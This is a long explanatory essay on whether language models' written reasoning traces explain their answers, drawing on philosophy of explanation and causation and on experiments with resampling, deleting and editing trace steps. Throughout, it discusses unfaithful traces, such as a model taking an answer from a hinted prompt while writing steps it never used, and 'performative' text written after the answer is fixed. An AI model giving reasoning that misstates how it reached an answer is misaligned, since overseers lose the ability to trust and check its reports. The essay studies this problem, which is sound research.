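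The model with borrowed traces is a clear example for the sceptic. Asked about a shark's bones, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. It answered about 82% of problems in its training range correctly. Most of its success came on short problems, as it solved nearly all those with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. The model without traces did slightly better overall, so the borrowed text evidently contributed nothing useful. The network must have solved the short problems without relying on the text's content.

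Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether a trace without wasted steps is evidence of planning, as Ye and colleagues had thought. They kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers whose traces included unnecessary quantities rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. About 90% or more of these unnecessary quantities were steps toward the original question's answer. The model had apparently learned to work toward the quantity that problems usually ask for, which looks like planning when the question does ask for it.

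### Invalid traces that still help

Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and that they didn't measure whether the traces faithfully recorded the computation. The model trained on traces with the first 30% of sentences scrambled never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model trained without traces. This is a good reason not to infer that invalid traces are useless. Something in them helped, perhaps the readable steps after the scrambled sentences.

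The errors behind the 31.6% figure support the same conclusion. Of the 750 invalid traces, 377 failed because a step used the wrong quantity. In 119 of those, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In another 234, the mistake didn't change the value. For example, one trace added 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of the number of its organs, but both numbers were 0. Such a trace may have contained every number the model needed. Another 352 invalid traces failed because the program couldn't parse them. In the paper's example, the trace used a capital U after defining a lower-case one.

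These traces are invalid but may be faithful, like the bus trace that averaged the speeds. A trace may also have helped produce the answer even if another could have replaced it, as with the courier's road through Linz.

A trace isn't necessarily unfaithful just because the model gives the same answer without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when the model had a strong initial belief, most answers were the same with or without a trace, but unfaithful traces were more common when the belief was weak.

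Puduppully and colleagues also caution against extrapolating directly from their small models to the most capable ones. The borrowed traces were useless by design, whereas developers commonly train large models by rewarding correct answers, which favours traces that help the model reach them. This training doesn't require valid steps, so invalid traces could still be common, but it gives less reason to expect traces as irrelevant as the lines about canned peas. The fall in validity on unfamiliar problems is more worrying, because people are especially likely to want an explanation when a problem is hard. Researchers would have to test large models directly to find out whether this also happens in them.

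### What a sceptic still has to show

To show that a trace doesn't explain an answer, a sceptic needs evidence that the trace's content didn't affect the answer. The borrowed traces come close to providing this evidence for short problems. On longer problems, though, the same model did little better than always answering 0, while the model trained on valid traces did much better. We would expect this if long problems require the text to carry intermediate results. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace whose steps affect the answer gives partial insight into the model's decision, even if it leaves out other causes.

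Anyone who claims that the explanation lies inside the network also needs to explain what happened there. Anthropic could do this for a model adding 36 + 59. But its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind prompts of only tens of words, and the traces of modern models can run to thousands of words. For most long answers, nobody yet has an internal explanation to replace the trace.

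Even a full account of the network might need to include the trace. If the network writes "72" while working on the bus problem and later reads it to calculate 72 + 36, an account of how it reached 108 has to include the written 72.

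## The view that several explanations can be correct together

The network's operations and the written trace can both help explain an answer. Explanatory pluralism holds more generally that one event can have several correct explanations, because people who ask why it happened may want to know different things. A pluralist needn't choose between the trace, the distribution of traces and the network, but must say what each explains.

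### Why 108 rather than what?

Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, which is not the same as a proposition or an argument. What counts as a good answer therefore depends partly on what the person asking wants to know.

The question often contains a contrast. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why it struck India rather than other countries that had a drought.

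Lipton's rule is to cite a cause that made the difference between what happened and the alternative. Often this is a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other. Untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a form of paralysis, only if Jones didn't have syphilis too.

The rule works well on the bus question. Suppose a run took the hours-first path to 108, and someone had expected 90, which is 10 hours at 9 km/h. The model gave 108 rather than 90 because it used both speeds. A run that averages the speeds also uses both but gets 105, so the model gave 108 rather than 105 because it weighted each speed by the time spent driving at it. If the question is why the model gave a number rather than no answer, the relevant causes are the prompt and the model's training.

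The daily path also weights each speed by time. Two readers of different traces could therefore give the same explanation of why the model said 108 rather than 105. Their explanations would differ only if someone asked about the path itself, such as why the model wrote 6 × 12 rather than 24 + 24 + 24. Some of the disagreement between such readers disappears once they state which alternative they are comparing the model's output with.

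Lipton leaves some problems open, including what to do when the two cases differ in several ways at once. He also points out that Jones is only a stand-in for Smith as he would have been without the disease, which we can't observe. Researchers who resample a trace come closer to the ideal comparison, because they compare a run with other ways the same run could have continued.

### Coarser and finer accounts

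Explanations can also differ in how much detail they include. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. On the bus question, the model computes a weekly distance, follows one path or the other, and runs on graphics chips. Two runs that take different paths have the same explanation at the first level but different ones at the second.

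In *Levels of Explanation Reconceived*, Potochnik argues that different levels of explanation offer different kinds of generality, which suit different circumstances. Potochnik thus rejects the assumption, often used to defend coarse explanations, that they are more general. The explanation "It weighted each speed by time" applies to both bus paths, and to any other model or person who solves the problem correctly. An account of how this network multiplies would apply to fewer systems but to many more questions, including ones unrelated to buses.

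Potochnik later made the bolder claim that science ultimately aims at understanding rather than truth, according to a review of her 2017 book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She holds that we gain understanding by grasping causal patterns, and that deliberately false assumptions can help us do this, as when physicists treat a gas as points that never interact. A pluralist about traces should be careful with this last part of her view, because a false story about a model might help someone predict what it does without being a correct explanation of it.

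### Kim's objection

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that no event has more than one explanation that is both complete and independent. In *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993), he reopened a dispute about whether an action such as climbing a ladder can have both a physiological explanation and one that cites the climber's goals and beliefs. Norman Malcolm had argued in 1968 that it can't, and Alvin Goldman had replied that it can. In a Spanish version of the paper, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), Kim agreed with Goldman, provided that at least one of the two explanations depends on the other or is incomplete. Under another version of his principle, we shouldn't accept two explanations of an event without some idea of how they are related.

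Liu (2001), in *A Nonreductionist's Solution to Kim's Explanatory Exclusion Problem*, and Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, both reconstruct his argument. In outline, it runs:

1. A causal explanation is correct only if the cause it cites really did produce the event.
2. Except in unusual cases, an event doesn't have two independent causes that are each sufficient for it.
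3. The climber's physiology is sufficient for the climb.
4. If the climber's goals and beliefs were a second sufficient and independent cause, the climb would have two such causes, and so would every other action.
5. The explanation that cites goals and beliefs must therefore depend on the physiological one, be incomplete, or be wrong.

The unusual cases are those of overdetermination, in which an event has two causes and each would have been sufficient without the other. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2002) reports Kim's examples of a fire started by both lightning and faulty wiring, and a man shot dead by two assassins. Kim suggested that a complete explanation of such an event should mention both causes, so there is still only one complete explanation. Beakley complains that Kim never defined "complete", and argues that the only workable reading is "sufficient". But on that reading,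 each assassin's shot is a complete explanation by itself, so Kim has to make an exception for these cases.

Liu lists five ways two supposed causes of an event can be related. They may be the same cause under two descriptions. One may depend on the other, as goals and beliefs depend on the brain. They may be parts of a single sufficient cause, or successive links in a chain. Or they may be independent and each sufficient, which is the only relation Kim's principle forbids.

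A trace and an account of the network pass this test. The network's operations produce the line "6 × 12 = 72", and later operations use it as input, so it is a link in the same chain. The principle has more force against the claim that a professor's hint and the written steps both explain the answer 108. The hint may have led the model to write those steps, which would make them links in one chain. Alternatively, neither may have been enough without the other. If each would have produced 108 by itself, the answer was overdetermined. These are different claims about the run, and someone who says only that both explain the answer hasn't said which claim is true.

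Pluralists have replied that Kim confuses causes with explanations. Liu reports Donald Davidson's version, in which causation holds between events however we describe them, while an explanation depends on the description. Describing a cause in a new way doesn't add a second cause. McIntyre (2002), in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion*, adds that if we accept only explanations in the most basic physical terms, we may miss what we wanted to explain. A list of the network's numerical operations needn't mention hours or kilometres, and someone could read all of it without learning why the answer was 108 rather than 105.

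Kim answered that even if we focus on explanations instead of causes, we still have to say how goals and beliefs can cause anything. Moore considers a stronger principle, on which a complete physical explanation makes even a dependent explanation unnecessary. According to *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Christian List and Peter Menzies argue the reverse, that the higher-level cause typically excludes the physical one.

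Kim's condition seems reasonable for claims about what caused a single answer, and pluralists lose little by accepting it. They can still include the trace, the hint and the network in their explanation as long as they say how these fit together. Moore's principle is a more serious threat to the trace, but only if a complete account of the network could omit the trace. A complete account has to include the trace when the network reads and uses its own written steps.

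### Three meanings of "not unique"

People who say that an answer has no unique explanation may have any of three situations in mind.

Different runs may have had different causes. If one run reached 108 by the hours-first path and another by the daily path, each run has its own explanation. Two readers who argue over which trace explains "the" answer are talking about different runs. The split between 55 hours-first runs and 35 daily runs in the earlier example is therefore no reason to doubt any of those 90 traces.

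A single run may also have several compatible explanations. The model gave 108 because it multiplied the hours at each speed, because it weighted the speeds correctly, because the software happened to sample "3", and because training had made correct methods likely. These can all be true because they answer different questions or describe different parts of one causal history.

In the remaining situation, at most one of the rival explanations is true, and the evidence isn't enough to tell which, if any. Suppose the prompt contains the professor's hint and the trace gives the hours-first steps. One explanation is that the steps alone produced 108, and another is that the hint alone did. Both are false if the hint and the steps each contributed. The text of the trace is consistent with all three possibilities.

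Only this last situation arises because we don't know enough about the model. Someone who knew everything about it would know what the hint had done, but they would still give different explanations for different runs, and several explanations of one run to people with different questions. We need more evidence when explanations conflict, but when they are compatible we only need to say which run and which question each one is about.

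### The Rashomon effect

Machine learning researchers often discuss competing explanations as the Rashomon effect, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The statistician Leo Breiman applied the name to models in 2001. According to *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025), he defined it to mean that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, yet each suggests a different view of which variables are important.

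Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives a simple example. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

Li then trained five kinds of model, all of which predicted the scores with low error. Li used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, to measure how much each input mattered to each model. In the formula, utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies (25 points against 24). The SHAP results had the same order for three of the models, but ranked delinquencies higher for the other two. The disagreement was modest, as inquiries ranked first and history second for all five.

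The rankings conflict only if they are meant to explain what determines a credit score. In that case at most one ranking of utilisation and delinquencies can be right, and here we know which one because Li wrote the formula. If each ranking is meant to explain only the one of the five models it came from, they can all be right. With real data nobody has the formula, so good predictions don't show that a model's ranking is true of the world.

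Gross and colleagues extended the idea to systems that make a series of decisions. They trained several neural networks to copy the same expert choices, starting each from different random values. They then used a formal checking method to work out every state each network could reach and what it would do there. Some networks behaved identically in every state they could reach, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them in that environment. They still differed in which inputs influenced them most. One might depend mainly on how much fuel is left, and another on position. These differences could matter when the environment changed, since combining several of the networks then sometimes worked better than using one.

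Li's own method produces sets of explanations in words. One language-model agent writes an explanation of the patterns in the data, another uses it to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions based on the errors. The method improved predictions of which customers would leave a company, how long patients would survive and which links people would click. Li calls the explanations faithful, meaning that they reflect the real relationships in the data. They could be faithful in this sense and still misdescribe how the language model made its predictions.

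The Rashomon effect is therefore a poor analogy for different traces from one model. Breiman's models, like those of Gross and colleagues, were trained separately and have different internal numbers, whereas the hours-first and daily traces come from one network. A closer analogy would be two conflicting accounts of one network's computation that fit all the evidence equally well. Researchers have studied this possibility for circuits, the parts of a network claimed to carry out a given behaviour.

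### Traces that lead other models to the same answer

A good explanation of why 108 is correct should help other people reach 108 themselves, but a good explanation of why the model said 108 doesn't have to. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested something similar, with models instead of people reading the explanations.

One study used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers took one model's trace for a problem, had another program delete any statement of the answer, and gave the trace to the other models in place of their own reasoning. On 100 problems that involved calculating a medical value from a patient's notes, sharing traces raised how often the models agreed from 25% to as much as 66%.

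Sharing traces increased the models' consistency much more than their accuracy. On average, the models solved about 32% of the medical problems with their own traces and between 23% and 39% with another model's, depending on which model wrote them. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 43% with its own traces to 24% with those of the smallest model. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 14% to 34% with traces from QwQ-32B. Shared traces often led models to the same wrong answer.

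Reinforcement learning could also raise agreement without raising accuracy. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on medical calculations, its traces led the other models to agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but those models' accuracy stayed at about 30%.

Pal and colleagues rightly keep this property separate from faithfulness. A trace that a model wrote to justify a hinted answer might lead other models to that answer as reliably as a trace the first model had actually used. The experiment adds to the evidence that the text of a trace can influence the answers of models that receive it, but it doesn't show that the trace influenced the answer of the model that wrote it.

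Agreement also does not show that a trace explains why an answer is correct, because an argument can be easy to follow and wrong. In a small study with 15 researchers in computing or healthcare, the traces that produced more agreement among models also got better ratings for clarity. The ratings were less closely related to the accuracy of the models that used the traces. This pattern is tentative because the study compared only four ways of producing traces, but it suggests that readers' confidence in a trace partly reflects how easily they can follow it to its conclusion.

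### Which explanations to reject

The most serious objection to pluralism is that it may force us to accept any plausible story. The number 108 is sacred in Hinduism and Buddhism, so it must appear often in the religious texts a model learns from. Someone could claim that the model output 108 because the number was familiar. This claim addresses a reasonable question (why 108 rather than a less famous number?) and doesn't contradict the other explanations. If pluralism requires nothing more of an explanation, pluralists have to accept this one.

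Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected to van Fraassen that if the context of a question alone decides which answers are relevant, any answer could count as an explanation. If he adds rules to prevent this, he has to accept that theories can have an objective merit besides fitting what we observe, which he wanted to deny. For language models, a pluralist can accept such rules. Researchers can change the input and see what happens, so they needn't let the person asking decide what counts as a cause.

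Changing the slower speed from 9 to 10 km/h, for example, would change the correct answer from 108 to 112 and so test the story about sacred numbers. If the model then outputs 112 about as often as it used to output 108, the fame of 108 explains little. Lipton's rule would then exclude the story, because the fame of 108 made no difference.

Some pluralists set weaker conditions. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, list five answers to "Why is that car red?", including the wavelengths it reflects, the fact that someone painted it red, and its owner's taste. They hold that a reason counts as an explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, helps the listener act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. The first two conditions sensibly exclude true but useless answers. The third is too loose for traces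 unless it specifies what an approximation may leave out. For example, "The model multiplied the hours by the speeds" is roughly true of a run in which the model also took a hint, but it omits the hint, which is what a person deciding whether to trust the answer most needs to know about.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, combine a strongly pluralist view with two checks on methods for explaining AI systems. A single method should give consistent explanations in relevantly similar cases, and different methods should agree with one another in comparable contexts. They put consistency within each method first because several unreliable methods could agree on a wrong explanation.

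These checks would reject good explanations of different runs if applied carelessly. If one run took the hours-first path and the next took the daily path, an accurate method should explain them differently. The methods need to agree about the same run and the same contrast. For example, resampling might show that a step made 108 more likely than 105, and changing a number in that step might change the answer accordingly. Those results would support each other. A second trace containing the same step would be little evidence of what the step did in the first run.

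## Whether the answer depended on the path taken

An obvious way to test whether a step mattered is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a run on the bus question writes 3 × 2 = 6 hours and ends in 108. Researchers remove that step, let the model continue 100 times without it, and still get 108 in 97 of the rollouts. (This model is more reliable than the one in the earlier example, which reached 108 about 78% of the time.) A sceptic will say the step had no effect on the answer. A defender of the produced trace will reply that this run did go through the step, whatever the model would have done otherwise. Both accept the result but disagree about what it takes for a step to have caused an answer.

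### The but-for test

Lawyers often use a but-for test of causation, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on this idea in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Cases like one by Ned Hall are a problem for the test. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test even though her rock broke the bottle.

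Philosophers call this preemption. One cause produces the effect, while a backup that would otherwise have produced it does nothing. The test also fails under overdetermination. If lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, removing either one would not prevent the fire.

The bus run looks like preemption. The model wrote the hours-first path, and the daily path was available as a backup. Because the daily path never started, the run is closest to another standard case, in which two assassins aim at a dictator and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. Lewis handled this case by looking at the intermediate steps. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second has already stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Similarly, once a trace contains 6 × 12 = 72 and 4 × 9 = 36, the model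 may be unlikely to start over on the daily path. If so, 108 depends on those two products, and they depend on the earlier steps.

This solution works only if the backup stops, but reasoning models often go back and check their work. It also assumes that causation passes along a chain, which isn't always plausible. In another of Hall's examples, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder did. A trace can have the same structure. A sign error may lead the model to notice and correct it, and the correction may lead to the right answer, without the error being a reason for that answer.

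### Holding the backup fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test in a different way. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from the fact we would cite if someone blamed Billy, which is that his rock didn't hit the bottle. We hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. Neither rock hits the bottle and it survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. By the same test, Billy's throw is not a cause. If we take away his throw, Suzy's rock still hits, and holding any other fact about what happened fixed would not save the bottle.

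More exactly, one thing caused another if:

- both happened;
- the effect would have failed to happen if the cause had been different and some set of other facts had stayed as they actually were;
- the cause includes nothing superfluous.

When the set of other facts is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. In the forest fire, the lightning and the match count as a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

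On the bus question, the run's trace contains the hours-first steps but not the daily steps. If we remove the hours-first steps and still keep the daily steps out, only the ten faulty traces from the earlier sample remain, and none of them gives 108. The hours-first steps therefore count as a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes holding everything off a path fixed in this way as a test of causation along that path.

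However, selecting those ten traces only roughly approximates the real procedure. The model was going wrong in those runs anyway, and if neither path had been available, it might have found a third. *Thought Branches* also discards rollouts where the removed content reappears, so its strict measure has a similar weakness.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on how we describe the case. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. If we use one variable for which track the train took, the flip did not cause the train to arrive. If we instead use two variables, one for whether the train went left and one for whether it went right, we can hold fixed that it didn't go left and imagine that the engineer had not flipped the switch. The train would then have taken neither track and would not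 have arrived, so the flip was a cause. Halpern would resist that conclusion on the ground that a train vanishing at a working switch is too abnormal to count.

The random draw that started the bus trace with "3" rather than "2" is like the switch. It explains why the run took the hours-first path, but it does little to explain why the run ended in 108, since both paths lead there. The multiplication that followed is more like the train's journey along the right-hand track. A defender of the produced trace can concede that the draw didn't cause the answer and still hold that the multiplication did.

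Dyrkolbotn (2017) raises a further difficulty in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. By Halpern's definition, Jane is not part of the cause of Bob's death. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of the cause, although she did nothing differently. Dyrkolbotn thinks Jane's status shouldn't depend on Julie's unused options. Researchers who test a trace face the same problem, because the result may depend on whether they delete a step, paraphrase it or replace it with a wrong number.

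### Backups inside the network

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks rely heavily on the but-for test. They switch off one component, or give it the activity it would have had on another input, and see whether the output changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose either of two neurons can raise a third neuron's activity to 0.90 by itself, and together they raise it to 0.95. Switching off either one lowers the third neuron's activity by only 0.05, so a search that tests one neuron at a time may miss both, even though switching off both would remove the whole effect.

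Preemption also occurs in language models, where researchers have found "backup heads", components that take over when others are switched off. According to Mueller, ordinary tests would find the active component but miss its backup. That seems right only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss, since with a perfect backup the tests would miss the active component too.

Mueller recommends switching off combinations of components, and also activating a component where it is normally inactive to see whether the behaviour appears. Testing every combination isn't feasible, as even 1,000 components form about 500,000 pairs. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each one's contribution can be measured.

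Written steps can be redundant too. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports an experiment that altered one step of a trace at a time and left the rest in place. The experiment revealed little about which steps were important, which the paper attributes to the model's ability to recover the answer from the other steps.

### How much a step changes the odds

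Du and colleagues' measure, advantage, is the change in the chance of an answer from adding a step:

advantage = chance of the answer after the step − chance of the answer just before it

The answer can be the correct one or the one the run gave, and Du and colleagues mostly use the one the run gave. They estimate each chance from only 50 rollouts, which gives an estimate near 50% a standard error of about seven percentage points, so they look for lasting shifts along the trace instead of judging each step separately. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points.

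In one geometry problem, the model's trace twice raised a possible error. The first was in the problem setup, and raising it didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second was in the coordinates of point A, where the model found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. A reader couldn't tell from the wording of the two steps which one mattered. Language models also did poorly when Du and colleagues asked them to pick out the consequential steps, particularly in traces that ended in a correct answer.

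Advantage resembles an extension that Lewis made to his theory for events that involve chance. There, one event depends on another if its chance would have been much lower without it. But advantage compares a step with whatever the model would typically write next, and that often includes the same step. If the model writes the step with probability p, then:

advantage = (1 − p) × (chance with the step − chance without it)

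For the hours-first path in the earlier example, this gives 0.45 × (1.00 − 0.78), or about 0.10. A step that the model writes 95% of the time and can't succeed without has an advantage of only 0.05, although the answer depends on it completely. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can have an advantage of zero, and they don't regard this as a flaw, because such a step adds no information about where the model is heading. That is a fair defence of advantage as a measure of prediction, but it also means that a low score is poor evidence that a step did nothing.

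Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of steps in the main set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. When the models answered without their long "thinking" traces, nearly every response to a problem from AIME, a hard American math competition, had at least one such step, while a smaller share of responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH problems did. We would expect this if a model has many ways to solve an easy problem, but also if it writes more padding when the problem is easy. Du and colleagues say that low advantage can mean either.

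Du and colleagues also counted the responses that were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-1.7B's share rose from 24% to 61%, though some of this rise may be because they left out the longest thinking traces and kept only 81% of the total. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But they estimated the chance of success at the first step from rollouts in which the model went on to write a full trace. A model that needed 50 lines of working every time, and always got them right, would score 100% from the start. The result therefore shows that the model became more reliable, but not whether it had the answer before it wrote anything.

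### Asking for the answer early

Researchers can test whether a model already has an answer by interrupting its reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the model answer immediately, both before the first sentence of a trace and after every sentence. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

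That 32% is an average over very different tasks. The table gives the share of traces in which the answer changed at least once, counting only changes that lasted for several sentences. GPT-OSS-20B is a small open model from OpenAI, set here to high reasoning effort.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of several answers | 33% | 36% |
| Maths problems with a numerical answer | 77% | 85% |
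| Writing a search query | 37% | 3% |
| Choosing a software tool | 1% | 4% |

The paper's title describes tool choice well but maths poorly. On the maths problems, most traces ended in a different answer from the one the model would have given without writing anything. Even in maths, much of the text came after the answer had settled. Datta and colleagues put this share at 32% to 67% of the trace on three harder sets of questions. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, in five models, 41% to 52% of tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. Scalena and colleagues shortened traces by up to 55%, with little loss of accuracy, by stopping once the answer was stable.

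A model may have an answer available before it writes a trace, but that early answer may not be what produces its final one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that removing the trace changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need it. Inserting a trace that argued for a wrong answer changed more answers. On a task about spotting anachronisms, where the trace helped accuracy least, this changed over half of the answers for every model.

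Philosophers call this pattern trumping. Suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. They would have advanced on the sergeant's order alone, but they obey the senior officer, so the major's order trumps the sergeant's. We can tell because they would have done something else if the major had given a different order. A trace is like the major's order if the model would reach the same answer without it, but would follow the trace if it were changed to support a different answer. This only shows that a trace can override the model's first answer. It doesn't prove that the original trace, which agreed with that answer, determined the final one.

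### Writing on after the answer is fixed

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the network's internal state after each step of a trace to estimate how much probability it gave the correct answer. They treated the model as committed once that probability passed 30%, and checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet. Across nine open models and seven sets of questions, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4% on one planning task to 92% on one set of academic questions.

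A mismatch can occur even when the trace has no fault. After writing "72 + 36" in a bus trace, the model may already have computed 108 internally. This would count as a mismatch, although the model is only about to finish the sum. The measure concerns when the answer arrives, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't test whether the steps led to it.

In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model seemed to have settled on an answer and kept writing. Replacing the text of those steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered accuracy more. This is good evidence that much of the late text had little effect on the answer.

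They also cut traces short at these steps and found accuracy 7.8 points higher than when they cut at random steps. We would expect random cuts to do worse, because they often fall before the model has worked out the answer, so this result adds less than it appears to. Neither test shows that the text before commitment had no effect on the answer, and the model may well have needed that text to commit.

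### Recovering from damaged traces

If a model has backup paths to an answer, it should be able to repair a damaged trace. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open models and 600 maths problems. They altered each trace at five points in seven ways, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact, or replacing a step with a Wikipedia paragraph. The model then continued from each altered trace eight times.

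Most models still got a majority of the eight right on nearly every problem. Recovery was weaker after early edits and in the smallest model. When von Recum and colleagues altered traces 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B recovered on 99% of problems and a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 65%. The researchers had kept only problems that all nine models could already solve, so backup routes to the answer should be plentiful. The edits also mostly left the earlier, correct steps in place.

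Models often responded to the damage by expressing doubt. After a passage about slavery and the US Constitution, one of them wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to its two-digit number. Recovering from a wrong step also made the rest of the trace 9% to 32% longer than before in eight of the nine models. The ninth wrote several times as much after nearly any edit, even a harmless one. Some of the extra text only dismisses the intrusion. But where a model redoes a calculation, the backup is doing work that it didn't have to do in the original run, as we would expect if the original steps had done that work.

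Paraphrasing the trace so far hurt accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The paraphrases kept the content but removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. When the paraphrase came early, four out of five models wrote about 60% less. Two traces can therefore share an approach and give a reader the same explanation, yet differ in how likely they are to lead to the right answer.

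### What low dependence means for the four views

The figure of 97 is compatible with the view that the produced trace explains the answer, just as Billy's rock doesn't show that Suzy's missed. The results on late text weaken that view because they suggest that long stretches of many traces contributed nothing. Its defenders should say that part of the trace explains the answer, and they need a test to identify that part.

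Those who look to the distribution can read the 97 directly as a sign that the step explains little about why the model usually answers 108.

Low dependence, which sceptics often cite, supports their case only when the backup produced the answer. The tool-choice results support them best, because the model gave the same answer before writing a word, and the maths results support them much less. Low dependence also cannot hold on every task. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on "maximally serial" tasks, in which each operation has to wait for the one before, a transformer's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its trace. Replacing the trace with unrelated text lowers accuracy to the best the model could do without a trace, and no amount of training can prevent this.

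A pluralist will ask which contrast needs explaining. The hours-first steps may explain why the run got 108 rather than 105, given that it didn't use the daily path, but they may explain almost nothing about why the model is so reliable.

### Telling an idle step from a working one

Deleting a step can't distinguish an unused step from a used step with a backup, because the answer stays the same in both cases. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) proposes testing each step twice, once with the rest of the trace intact and once with the rest disrupted, and averaging the two effects to get the step's "true-thinking score". Suppose that disturbing a step lowers the chance of the answer 108 from 100% to 97% when the other steps are intact, and from 90% to 20% when they aren't. The score is then (3 + 70) / 2, or 36.5 points, while the first test alone would show an effect of only 3 points. An unused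 step would have an effect close to zero in both tests.

This is an improvement, but it can credit a step that did nothing in the run we care about. Suppose again that the model copied 108 from the professor's hint and wrote the hours-first steps without using them. If researchers disrupt the hint along with everything else, the steps may well lead the model to 108, because they are correct and informative. They would then get a high score for what they could have done. Similarly, if we imagine that Suzy never threw, Billy's throw determines the outcome. This is why Halpern allows us to hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. A fair test should therefore keep the hint, which was in the prompt, and leave out the daily path, which was not in the trace.

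Researchers could do this by changing a number instead of deleting a step. They would leave the prompt alone, change "6 × 12 = 72" to "6 × 12 = 84" in the finished trace, and remove any later statement of the total. They would then make the model answer before it can write a correction or try the daily path. An answer of 120 (84 + 36) would show that the model computes its answer from the written numbers even with the hint in the prompt. This would be strong evidence that the model used the original 72.

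An answer of 108 would be harder to interpret. The model might never have used the written numbers, or it might have used 72 in the original run and switched to the hint, or to a calculation of its own, only because 84 looked wrong. To tell which, researchers would have to examine the unaltered run and find out whether the network used the written 72 to produce 108.

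## Whether the computation inside the model has a single correct description

Examining the unaltered run can show whether the network used the written 72, but only if the network's internals support a single answer. Sceptics who think the explanation lies inside the network usually assume that they do. Cognitive scientists disputed a similar assumption about the mind in the 1970s, when they had little evidence besides behaviour.

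### Matching outputs and matching algorithms

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways in which a computer program can match a person. The two are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. A program that always takes the hours-first path and one that always takes the daily path are only weakly equivalent. Pylyshyn thought that evidence such as response times could help identify the algorithm, much as Siegler used timings to separate children who counted up from those who remembered the answer.

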